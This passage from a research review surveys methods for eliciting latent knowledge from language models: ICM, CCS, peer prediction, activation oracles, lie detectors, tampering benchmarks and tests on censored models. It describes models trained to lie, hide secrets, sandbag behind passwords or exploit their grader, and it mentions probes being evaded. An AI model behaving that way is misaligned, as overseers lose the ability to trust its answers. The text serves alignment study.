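If human labels teach a model to imitate humans, developers could try training without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The algorithm searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself, then trains the model on them.

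ICM gives a set of labels *D* the score

*U*(*D*) = *α* × Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

The first part is high when the model can predict each label *yᵢ* for example *xᵢ* from the other labeled examples, and *α* sets its weight. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. Without these rules, the algorithm might give every example the same label, because that makes the labels very easy to predict.

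The search usually starts from about eight random labels. It picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely under the model given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and checks the score. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a bad start. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

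Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. The scores below are percentages of correct answers after training on each kind of label. For the replies, an answer counts as correct if it matches the majority of four human raters.

| Task | True labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Judging claims that involve common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
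| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | (65.5 with one human rating per example) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The blog posts are the most useful case for ELK because the right answers come from what bloggers said about themselves, not from anyone's judgment of the text. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so a perfect simulator of those annotators would also have scored 60%. ICM scored almost 80%, nearly as high as a model trained on the true answers.

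Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did worse than ICM. The model may have imitated the annotators, but their labels would have taught it very little about the task even if it had no tendency to imitate people. On the 48 examples used for prompting, the annotators were right only 53.8% of the time, little better than guessing.

ICM removes the reward for matching human mistakes, but the labels that fit together best still might not be the true ones. Labels for "people would believe this" can also be free of contradictions, and a model that understands people could predict each label from the rest. The misconceptions test is evidence against the model simulating a gullible person, since such a simulator would fail it, but the test can't rule out a simulator of a well-informed person, which would pass.

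*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explicitly connects coherence with simplicity. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by their joint probability under the pretrained model, so the most coherent answers are the ones with the shortest description in that model's terms. ICM should therefore find the truth if the truth takes fewer bits to describe than the alternatives, but whether it does was already disputed for ordinary training.

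Wen and colleagues built one task to make ICM fail. They paired poems so that exactly one in each pair mentioned the sun, and they labeled that one as better. The model was asked which poem was better but wasn't told the rule. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connected the quality of a poem with the sun. If the owner's concept of a safe diamond were as foreign to the predictor, ICM wouldn't find it either.

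### When something else stands out more than truth

The standard tests of these methods may be too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of prompts and probes on 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, using data changed in ways they expect to see in real use. They didn't test fine-tuning, so their results don't apply directly to ICM. Instead, they repeatedly prompted a model with its own earlier labels, a method that Shrivastava and colleagues had found to be about as accurate as ICM while using much less compute.

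In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. Adding a character to the prompt who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The test with the character is fairly close to the choice between translator and simulator, since the methods were partly picking up what the character believed.

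Asking for the truth explicitly often didn't help. For a set of political statements, one prompt was about whether each statement was accurate, and another was about which political side it favored. Even with the accuracy prompt, almost every method gave answers that matched the political side better than the statement's accuracy. The only exceptions were certain combinations of many probes.

Rare events were also a problem. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labeled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. An owner looking for tampering would similarly have many ordinary days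 and few or no known thefts to learn from.

The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. On a mixture of math solutions and statements of political values, a good method should give extreme scores only to the math. But every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored the political statements about as extremely as the math. Combining unsupervised training with easy labeled examples and pooling many predictors each helped sometimes, but not reliably.

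Canavan and colleagues found all these failures by checking against true labels. Someone using the same methods where no true labels exist might not notice such failures until the consequences were serious.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* also needs no true labels, but it compares the answers of several models. Economists developed it as a way to pay people for answers that nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses it to train language models.

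A small model called the expert estimates how likely one participant is to give a certain answer *Aₜ*, first without help and then after seeing another participant's answer *Aₛ*. The second participant earns

log *P*(*Aₜ* | *Aₛ*) − log *P*(*Aₜ*).

If the expert starts at 20% and the answer it sees raises this to 40%, the participant who gave that answer earns log 2, or about 0.69. If a misleading answer lowers it to 10% instead, the participant loses the same amount. The idea is that true and informative answers usually help predict what others will say, because the others are answering about the same world.

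Qiu and colleagues state the classical theorem behind the method. If everyone has the same expectations about how the answers are related, no participant can gain by being the only one to lie, and no other stable arrangement gives a higher expected reward than honesty. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants whose expectations differ, but it requires a large and varied pool of participants and experts.

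In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert model that scored the answers had only 135 million parameters. Training on its scores restored most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. In other tests, such judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

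The result is encouraging for weak supervisors, but the set-up favored honesty. Three of the four copies weren't trying to deceive anyone, so an honest answer could predict other honest answers. The model could also answer correctly before Qiu and colleagues trained it to deceive, and restoring an old behavior may be easier than creating one that human labels never encouraged.

In the vault example, every participant might be a human simulator. They would then predict each other's answers well, and a lone honest reporter that answered "no" might help the expert less than one that answered "yes". Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only participants who deceive on their own, and leave collusion to further research. But simulators could agree without communicating if they had learned from the same kind of labels.

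### Describing a better supervisor

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests an idea similar to the contest proposal of tagging each label with its judge. Each training prompt includes a description of the evaluator, and after training the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training prompts.

In its addition experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which was between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing. When the user was right, it received at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero.

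| Training | Agreed with wrong sums | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct descriptions combine two different outcomes. Of nine runs that differed only in their random seed, six learned to respond strongly to the description and three kept the original model's tendency to agree. Assuming those three still agreed with about 47% of wrong sums, the other six agreed with about 9% on average. Anyone arguing that training favors honesty would have to explain why the same data and reward produced both outcomes.

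The reward rule also makes the test easier than it looks. Whenever *s* was below 1, correcting the user earned a higher reward than agreeing, and the prompt identified these cases. The model only had to continue a pattern that had been rewarded in training. For tampering that fools every judge, no training example would reward the right answer. The training without descriptions was closer to ELK in one respect. If values of *s* were equally common across the range, the average reward for agreeing with a wrong sum was 1, the same as for correcting it, so the reward did not favor honesty. The model went on agreeing almost as often as before.

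A second experiment trained a Llama model on political articles with a known slant and then asked it for unbiased ones. Correct descriptions raised its rate of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82% before this training, so the descriptions reversed only part of the drop caused by the slanted data. One Claude model graded the answers and another wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

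### Who knows the right answers

All these experiments need somebody who knows the right answers, so most of them use questions that people can answer. Records that the supervisors never see, such as the bloggers' descriptions of themselves, can extend the tests a little beyond what the supervisors know. Chess puzzles can too, because they have known best moves that a weak player would miss. But to test a case where a perfect photograph hides the theft of an object from its pedestal, the testers would have to arrange the theft themselves, so people would already understand the case.

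Language models may also have been trained on the answers, or something like them, during pretraining. Burns and colleagues worry that knowledge nobody has written down could be harder to elicit. They tried to avoid this problem by using image models pretrained without labels. After training on labels from a weaker classifier, the stronger model was still considerably more accurate than that classifier. This makes it less likely that leaked answers explain all of the improvement, though the experiment tested only things people can easily recognize in pictures.

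A weak model's mistakes may also differ in kind from those of the vault's owner. The model gets a question wrong because it lacks ability, whereas the owner would be wrong because a plan had produced misleading evidence. Burns and colleagues suggest having young schoolchildren supervise strong models. This would make the mistakes human, but it wouldn't reproduce the search for plans that look good, which can make a rare mistake common.

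Wen and colleagues tested their labels under optimization pressure. They used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet to score well with that reward model over 250,000 practice episodes. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on math and code. But the final grades came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they wouldn't have revealed whether the assistant had learned to give false answers that this model also scored highly.

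## Experiments that try to recover knowledge a model does not report

Researchers can start with a model that has the right answer but doesn't give it, instead of training one on flawed answers. If they also know the answer, they can check whether a method recovers it. But researchers usually create the concealment themselves, and it may be easy to undo. As in the experiments on training, a method that reports what humans believe may also pass.

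### Answers that flip under negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the truth inside language models without using any labels. (Burns was later the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.) Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered yes and once answered no. The model reads both versions. A probe, which is a small classifier attached to the model's activations, then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for yes and *p*⁻ for no. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss small on average:

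*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 50% every time, so the second term penalizes it unless it gives one of the versions a probability near zero. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activation of the "yes" versions from each one's activation, and do the same for "no", so that the probe can't just detect which word is present.

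Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so something in its activations still tracked the right answers even as its output became less accurate.

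The trouble is that truth isn't the only thing that flips when you negate a statement. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, but most people believe it is no:

| What the probe detects | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| What most people believe | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both versions are true | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.7125 |

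The direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, as they did with ARC's labels. So does any other rule that divides questions into two groups. For example, you could sort questions by whether they contain an even number of letters, give (1, 0) to one group and (0, 1) to the other, and get a loss of zero.

Which of these rules CCS finds depends on what stands out in the activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar and colleagues, is the standard source for the objection that such methods may find the most prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, their wording. CCS then assumes that the next most prominent difference is the one between true and false.

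A probe that tracks Levinstein and Herrmann's "true and easy to check online" would also satisfy CCS on well-known facts. For an obscure fact, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and easy to check, so the probe would output (0, 0) and have a loss of 1. Obscure questions would therefore rule out this property, but not "what an expert would believe".

The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, though they describe a way to choose between the readings that in principle needs none. CCS is now mostly of historical interest because simple probes trained on labels beat it in the next experiment.

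### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They trained each of eight base models separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

Bob's mistakes follow a rule. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it is in the *eastern* hemisphere, so he is wrong about both Sydney and New York. On addition problems, he accepts an answer whose first digit is one too high, so he thinks 23 + 45 is 78.

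The main test trains a probe on Alice's easiest questions and applies it to Bob's hardest. On Alice's questions, the right answer and what the model is about to say are the same, so a probe could learn either. With Bob, they differ. Mallen and colleagues evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

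| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on yes/no pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference between the average true and average false activation | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

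CCS did much worse with more data, even though it needs no labels and was therefore supposed to be able to learn from questions nobody could answer. It was also more sensitive to wording than the best labeled probe. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the questions put to one model, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the share that the probe recovered fell only from 87% to 83%. In its favor, CCS rarely learned to follow the model's output, whereas the labeled probes sometimes did.

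Probes on a model's middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what Bob was about to say instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions, a rule that requires no labels for Bob. They also built an anomaly detector that separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, though Johnston and colleagues later had mixed results with such detectors.

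This is good evidence that a model can keep representing the right answer in a context where it has learned to give a wrong one. But Bob's mistakes were only a shallow addition to knowledge the model already had or had just learned as Alice. Most of the models got their quirks through small adjustments to their weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69%, a modest drop but in the worrying direction.

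A probe for human belief would have passed easily, because Alice's answers are what a competent person would say. People know where Sydney is and can add 23 and 45, and the "hard" questions are hard only for these models. So the experiment distinguishes the truth from Bob's rules and from the model's output, but it does not distinguish between ARC's two reporters.

### A diamond in a Python list

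One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is much closer to the SmartVault. It consists of short Python programs in which a vault is a list containing a Diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements then record how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

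In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code for the other two measurements so that they always look right. The robber takes the diamond, and all three measurements still indicate that it is there. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is in the vault.

The detector gets a trusted set, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where some are wrong and the errors are not labeled. Its score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. A reporter that only repeated the measurements would not rank either kind above the other.

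One of the more successful methods relies on botched tampering. In 15% of the untrusted programs, some measurements are positive and others negative, so something odd must have happened. The method trains a probe to tell these cases from clean ones, then looks for the same signs in programs where all the measurements agree. Another method first removes from the activations whatever predicts the measurements, in the hope that a probe trained on the trusted set will then have to use the truth. The results depended heavily on the dataset:

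- **Diamonds:** four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well they did. Their text puts all four well short of a probe trained on the true answers, while their summary table has them coming close to it.
- **Stories about an AI told to make a profit, which may deceive its auditor:** the search for signs of tampering did best but remained far from perfect. Some baselines ranked fake successes *above* real ones.
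- **Rewritten texts, where the measurements check for traces of a particular edit:** the search for signs of tampering beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth.
- **Programs that pass their tests but may be wrong:** no method helped much, and the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods.

This is a better test for ELK than Alice and Bob because a simulator of someone who trusts the sensors would fail it. A simulator of someone better informed could still pass, since a programmer who reads the code carefully can see that the diamond is gone. In the stories, the correct answers come from GPT-4's judgment of what happened, so a reporter that predicted that judgment would get a perfect score.

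The tampering is also easier to find than in ARC's worst case. Roger and colleagues wrote the tricks by hand, as templates that a program filled in. They did not search for tricks that a detector would miss, and failed attempts left evidence behind. The methods did worse on the last two datasets, where tampering leaves no strong evidence of that kind, but those datasets were also harder for other reasons.

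### Asking dishonest models to be honest

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared a wide range of methods on versions of Anthropic's commercial model Claude that give dishonest answers in five settings. They didn't let any method learn from labeled examples from the setting where they tested it, because nobody could supply such examples in the cases that matter.

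| Setting | What the model conceals | Evidence that it knows | Would an outsider's belief be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | A fact that its assigned role gives it reason to deny | It answers correctly without the role | Yes |
| Harm Pressure | The right answer, when the user seems to want to do harm | It answers correctly when the question is neutral | Yes |
| Password Lock | Solutions to math problems, unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password | Yes |
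| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction written in a simple cipher | It follows the instruction | Only after breaking the cipher |
| Auditing game | A trained tendency to exploit flaws in the model that grades it | Some unusual prompts bring out traces of it | No |

Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Training them on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that described an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. The training examples were unrelated to the tests. In one example, a car-repair assistant that had been told to play down safety problems admitted this when asked.

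Any further training might have disrupted a fragile habit of lying, so Wang and colleagues also trained models on code, ordinary instructions and web text. These controls did clearly worse. More complicated approaches, such as adding an "honesty" direction to the activations or training a separate honest persona, failed to beat the simple ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) extends the persona idea by training a persona with access to the model's internal states.

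Showing a model its own statement in a new conversation and asking whether it was false already detected lies quite well, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Honesty training with a suitable prompt raised this to 0.88. Probes trained to detect truth did badly enough in early tests that Wang and colleagues stopped working on them, although they warn that more effort on probes might produce better results.

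These models often identify their own lies when asked separately, which is convenient but also shows how limited their deception was. They had learned to lie in certain situations, but not to maintain the lie when asked about it elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues say they made no great effort to build models that would.

Scores also varied widely between the settings included in these averages. The best method reached or came close to 80% honesty on MASK, Harm Pressure and the cipher. Progress was smallest in the auditing game, where honesty training alone reached 36% and prompting alone reached 10%. A reporter that gives human beliefs would have the least evidence to use in this setting, because nothing in the conversation points to the hidden goal. The low score might mean that the methods are bad at eliciting knowledge people don't share, or that the model knows little about its own goal.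 Wang and colleagues couldn't determine the highest possible score.

### Reading a model's activations into words

Whereas a probe answers one fixed question, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. This setup is close to ARC's original picture of a reporter attached to a predictor.

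The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder symbols, and the researchers add one activation vector *v* from the target model to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, none of which included activations from a model with a secret. In some, it had to describe the target's instructions or answer a yes-or-no question about a text given to the target. In others, it had to predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations.

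Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models built to keep secrets. The original model came from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). It plays Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%.

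*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested many techniques on three families of secret-keeping models. The most effective in every family, ahead of those that look inside the model, was to write the beginning of a passage, such as "The secret is", and let the model continue. The oracles later matched or beat the best version of this technique on two of the three families. These models are an easy test, because they reveal their secrets when someone starts the sentence for them.

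An oracle might also succeed through a shortcut called *text inversion*, in which it reconstructs the text the model has just read and answers from that. This is possible because activations contain a lot of information about the text. Such an oracle would report what any reader of the text would conclude, which is roughly what a human simulator does.

To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people and collected activations while the models read only "My name is" and a name, which doesn't reveal facts such as the person's favorite food. The oracles answered about 14% of questions about such facts correctly on the open models, up from about 5% for the same models without the training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the biographies correctly, so the oracles recovered only a small part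 of what the models had learned. Some of the rest may not have been present in a readable form, since the same models did little better than chance when the questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions.

Oracles also guess confidently when they don't know. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of measuring confidence on the secret-word task. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless for every oracle tested. The best approach was to list the possible words and have the oracle score each one, which also made its answers more accurate. This works only if the auditor can already list the possibilities, and ARC worries about tampering that nobody has thought of.

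*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers. It still treats text inversion as an obstacle to evaluation, and it expects the largest gains to come from a training task that nobody has found yet. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that fail to report particular concepts. Those concepts may still be present in the activations, so an oracle's failure to mention one is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

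A correct answer can also be misleading. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes in words how fine-tuning changed a model's activations, and counts a success when the description mentions the word associated with that model. The word "book" looked unusually easy to recover, but with one Qwen model it also appeared in 40% of the descriptions of versions associated with other words. Counting only the successes would therefore overstate how often the method read the word from the activations.

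### Recognizing an answer without giving it

Police examiners sometimes show a suspect several possible details of a crime and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions. For each question the model knows, the method subtracts the model's average activation at the wrong options from its activation at the correct one, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction *w*. On a new question, the method treats the option whose activation points furthest along *w* as the one the model recognizes.

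Eight models were told to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions the models didn't know the answer to, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40. Adding the direction *w* to the activations at a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so that model uses *w* to some extent when it answers.

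The comparison with unknown questions helps because a wrong answer can reflect ignorance as well as concealment. When Dingeto tested models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge, recognition fell to the level for unknown questions. When training had only taught the model to withhold its answers, recognition stayed at 0.85. It was 0.63 for a model that had learned to hide its ability more naturally by imitating a weaker model.

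Dingeto describes the method as needing no labeled truths, but computing *w* in the standard way requires knowing which of the model's honest answers were correct. A version without labels finds a similar direction by looking for the largest differences between options, which raises the same question as CCS about what stands out most. The right answers are also the ones in the answer key, so a direction for "the option an expert would choose" would work just as well.

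Examining the models' internals improved detection only slightly over observing their behavior. For a model that answered well only when given a password, the internal detector had an AUROC of 0.89, the behavioral detector 0.85, and the two combined 0.93. For another model, the behavioral detector alone did slightly better. Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to hide its recognition could defeat the method, and cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which optimized activations reduced a probe's detection rate to zero while the harmful behavior continued.

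### Whether the test models were lying

All these tests assume that the model believes something other than what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, checked this assumption in seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that it held for most of them. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or just learned to produce the sentence. In either case, a detector that finds no lie is right, and the researchers would wrongly count it as a failure.

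Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One believes that every user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine form *allée*. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing and answers that it has no information. The belief also affects its answers to kinds of question that weren't in its training, which is better evidence that it is a belief and not a reflex. This effect is much more consistent than in earlier models with the same secret.

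They then tested four lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models with instructions to lie. A score of 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing. On the ordinary models, all four did better the more capable the model was. The results for the trained models were much worse:

| Detector | Score on trained models |
|---|---|
| Two earlier detectors, one using activations and one using the probabilities of yes-or-no replies | 0.50 and 0.52 |
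| New activation probe, trained on answers to "Did you lie?" and similar questions | 0.65 |
| Language model reading the written reasoning | 0.82 |

When the underlying models were instructed to lie, typical scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. Earlier successes at detecting lies are therefore weak evidence about lies that come from training. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in the released code for one earlier probe, which had been reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. The corrected detection rate was 73.2%.

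These models are a harder test for a reporter of human belief than most of the others. Nobody reading the translation request would know the user's sex, so the right report is that the model believes something there is no evidence for. The probes did poorly on this kind of question.

The one strong result comes from Cooney and colleagues, who kept only models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their reasoning, so a detector that reads the reasoning was bound to have an advantage. They point out that some circularity is unavoidable, because researchers can't show that a model is lying until they establish what it believes, and that already requires a lie detector that works in at least one setting. Models with perfectly hidden beliefs therefore can't be included in the test. Researchers can at least avoid installing the secret themselves by using models whose developers had their own reasons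 for suppressing answers, such as the Chinese models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026).

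## Tests on language models in public use

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain political subjects, so researchers can study concealment that no experimenter designed. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Helena Casademunt, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues asked such models about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused, dodged the question or made false claims, but sometimes they answered correctly.

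### Ninety questions with known answers

Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest accuracy scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. A refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false claim scored close to zero, so most of the questions they kept drew false claims. The results therefore don't measure how often these models make false claims in ordinary use.

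To compile the correct answers, the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times. They kept facts that appeared in at least three of its answers and that a Google model judged correct. This left more than 1,500 facts, including that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996.

Each model then answered every question ten times. The table gives the percentage of facts that each model stated correctly more often than it contradicted. GPT-4.1-mini itself scored 97.8% on this measure.

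| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just asking | 68.8 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 41.3 | 39.5 |
| Instructing the model to be truthful | 76.1 | 26.9 | – | – | – |
| Writing the start of its answer | 77.4 | 36.7 | – | – | – |
| Training it on honest replies about other subjects | 77.3 | 73.2 | – | – | – |
| Pushing its activations in a "truthful" direction | 84.9 | 39.5 | – | – | – |
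| Putting 16 correct answers to other questions in the prompt | 85.9 | 49.7 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 67.2 |
| Having it continue a document instead of a chat | 85.1 | 60.9 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 80.5 |

The document in the last row shows a "censored Chinese AI" avoiding the question, followed by a comment that a more objective AI would have answered differently. It ends where that AI's answer would begin. When DeepSeek-R1 continued this document, the share of its answers that contradicted a listed fact fell from 37.6% to 5.6%.

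The 16 correct answers seem to work mainly by disrupting the habit of censorship. Filling the prompt with random chat also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more honest, and 32 correct answers helped less than 16. Training had a similarly ambiguous effect. Training on ordinary instructions and replies, not designed to encourage honesty, made the models more truthful, but most or all of the gain disappeared when DeepSeek wrote the replies. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original replies may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values.

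Removing the two smaller models' tendency to refuse brought their refusal rates below 1%, but they still made false claims. The share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that contradicted a listed fact rose from 45% to 58%, apparently because it replaced some refusals with false claims.

One method has the model write the user's next message, in the hope that it will reveal more when it isn't speaking as the assistant. Cywiński and colleagues, among others, had used it successfully on models that they had trained to keep secrets. On the censored models it recovered only 53.6% and 18.4% of the facts, less than asking directly did. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote another censored reply. Success on secrets that researchers planted themselves therefore doesn't reliably predict success on a model that somebody else trained.

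### How sure we can be that the models knew

The best evidence that the models already knew about the censored subjects is that none of the methods gave them any facts about those subjects. Training on unrelated examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 26.5% to 73.2%, so the additional facts had to come from the model itself. It could have guessed some of them, such as that a government crackdown led to arrests, but the year Li Hongzhi left China is hard to guess.

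We know much less about the facts that a model never stated. After honesty training, Qwen3-VL-8B still contradicted about 20% of the facts more often than it stated them. It might have been concealing those facts, or it might never have learned them. Researchers who plant a secret in a model don't face this ambiguity, because they know what they taught it.

A high score also doesn't show whether a model reported its own beliefs or simulated another source. The list of facts came from one Western model, and another checked it. A censored model could therefore get a perfect score by predicting what a Western model would say, without consulting any belief of its own. In the document method, the model is told that the official answer is wrong and asked what a different AI would write, which is practically a request for such a prediction. The recovered facts are no less true if the model produced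 them this way.

The models were also fairly good at identifying their own false answers when Casademunt and colleagues presented those answers as another model's. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on truthful answers and the accuracy on untruthful ones, so guessing would score 50%.

| Who or what judged the answers | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
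| The model that wrote them, told that another model had | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model that wrote them, asked whether it had said anything false | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A probe on the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Casademunt and colleagues conclude that lie detection may be "a surprisingly easy problem". But they left out answers on which their measures of honesty gave conflicting results, which probably made the task easier. The models also showed no sign of having been trained to defend their false answers when questioned later. The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to deny what they believed.

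Casademunt and colleagues take the probe's success as further evidence that the models represent which censored statements are true, but their own validation tests give some reason for doubt. On a standard set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes had AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes that distinguish true answers from popular mistakes this poorly may be responding to something else in the censored answers, such as the style of an official statement.

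### What developers report about honesty

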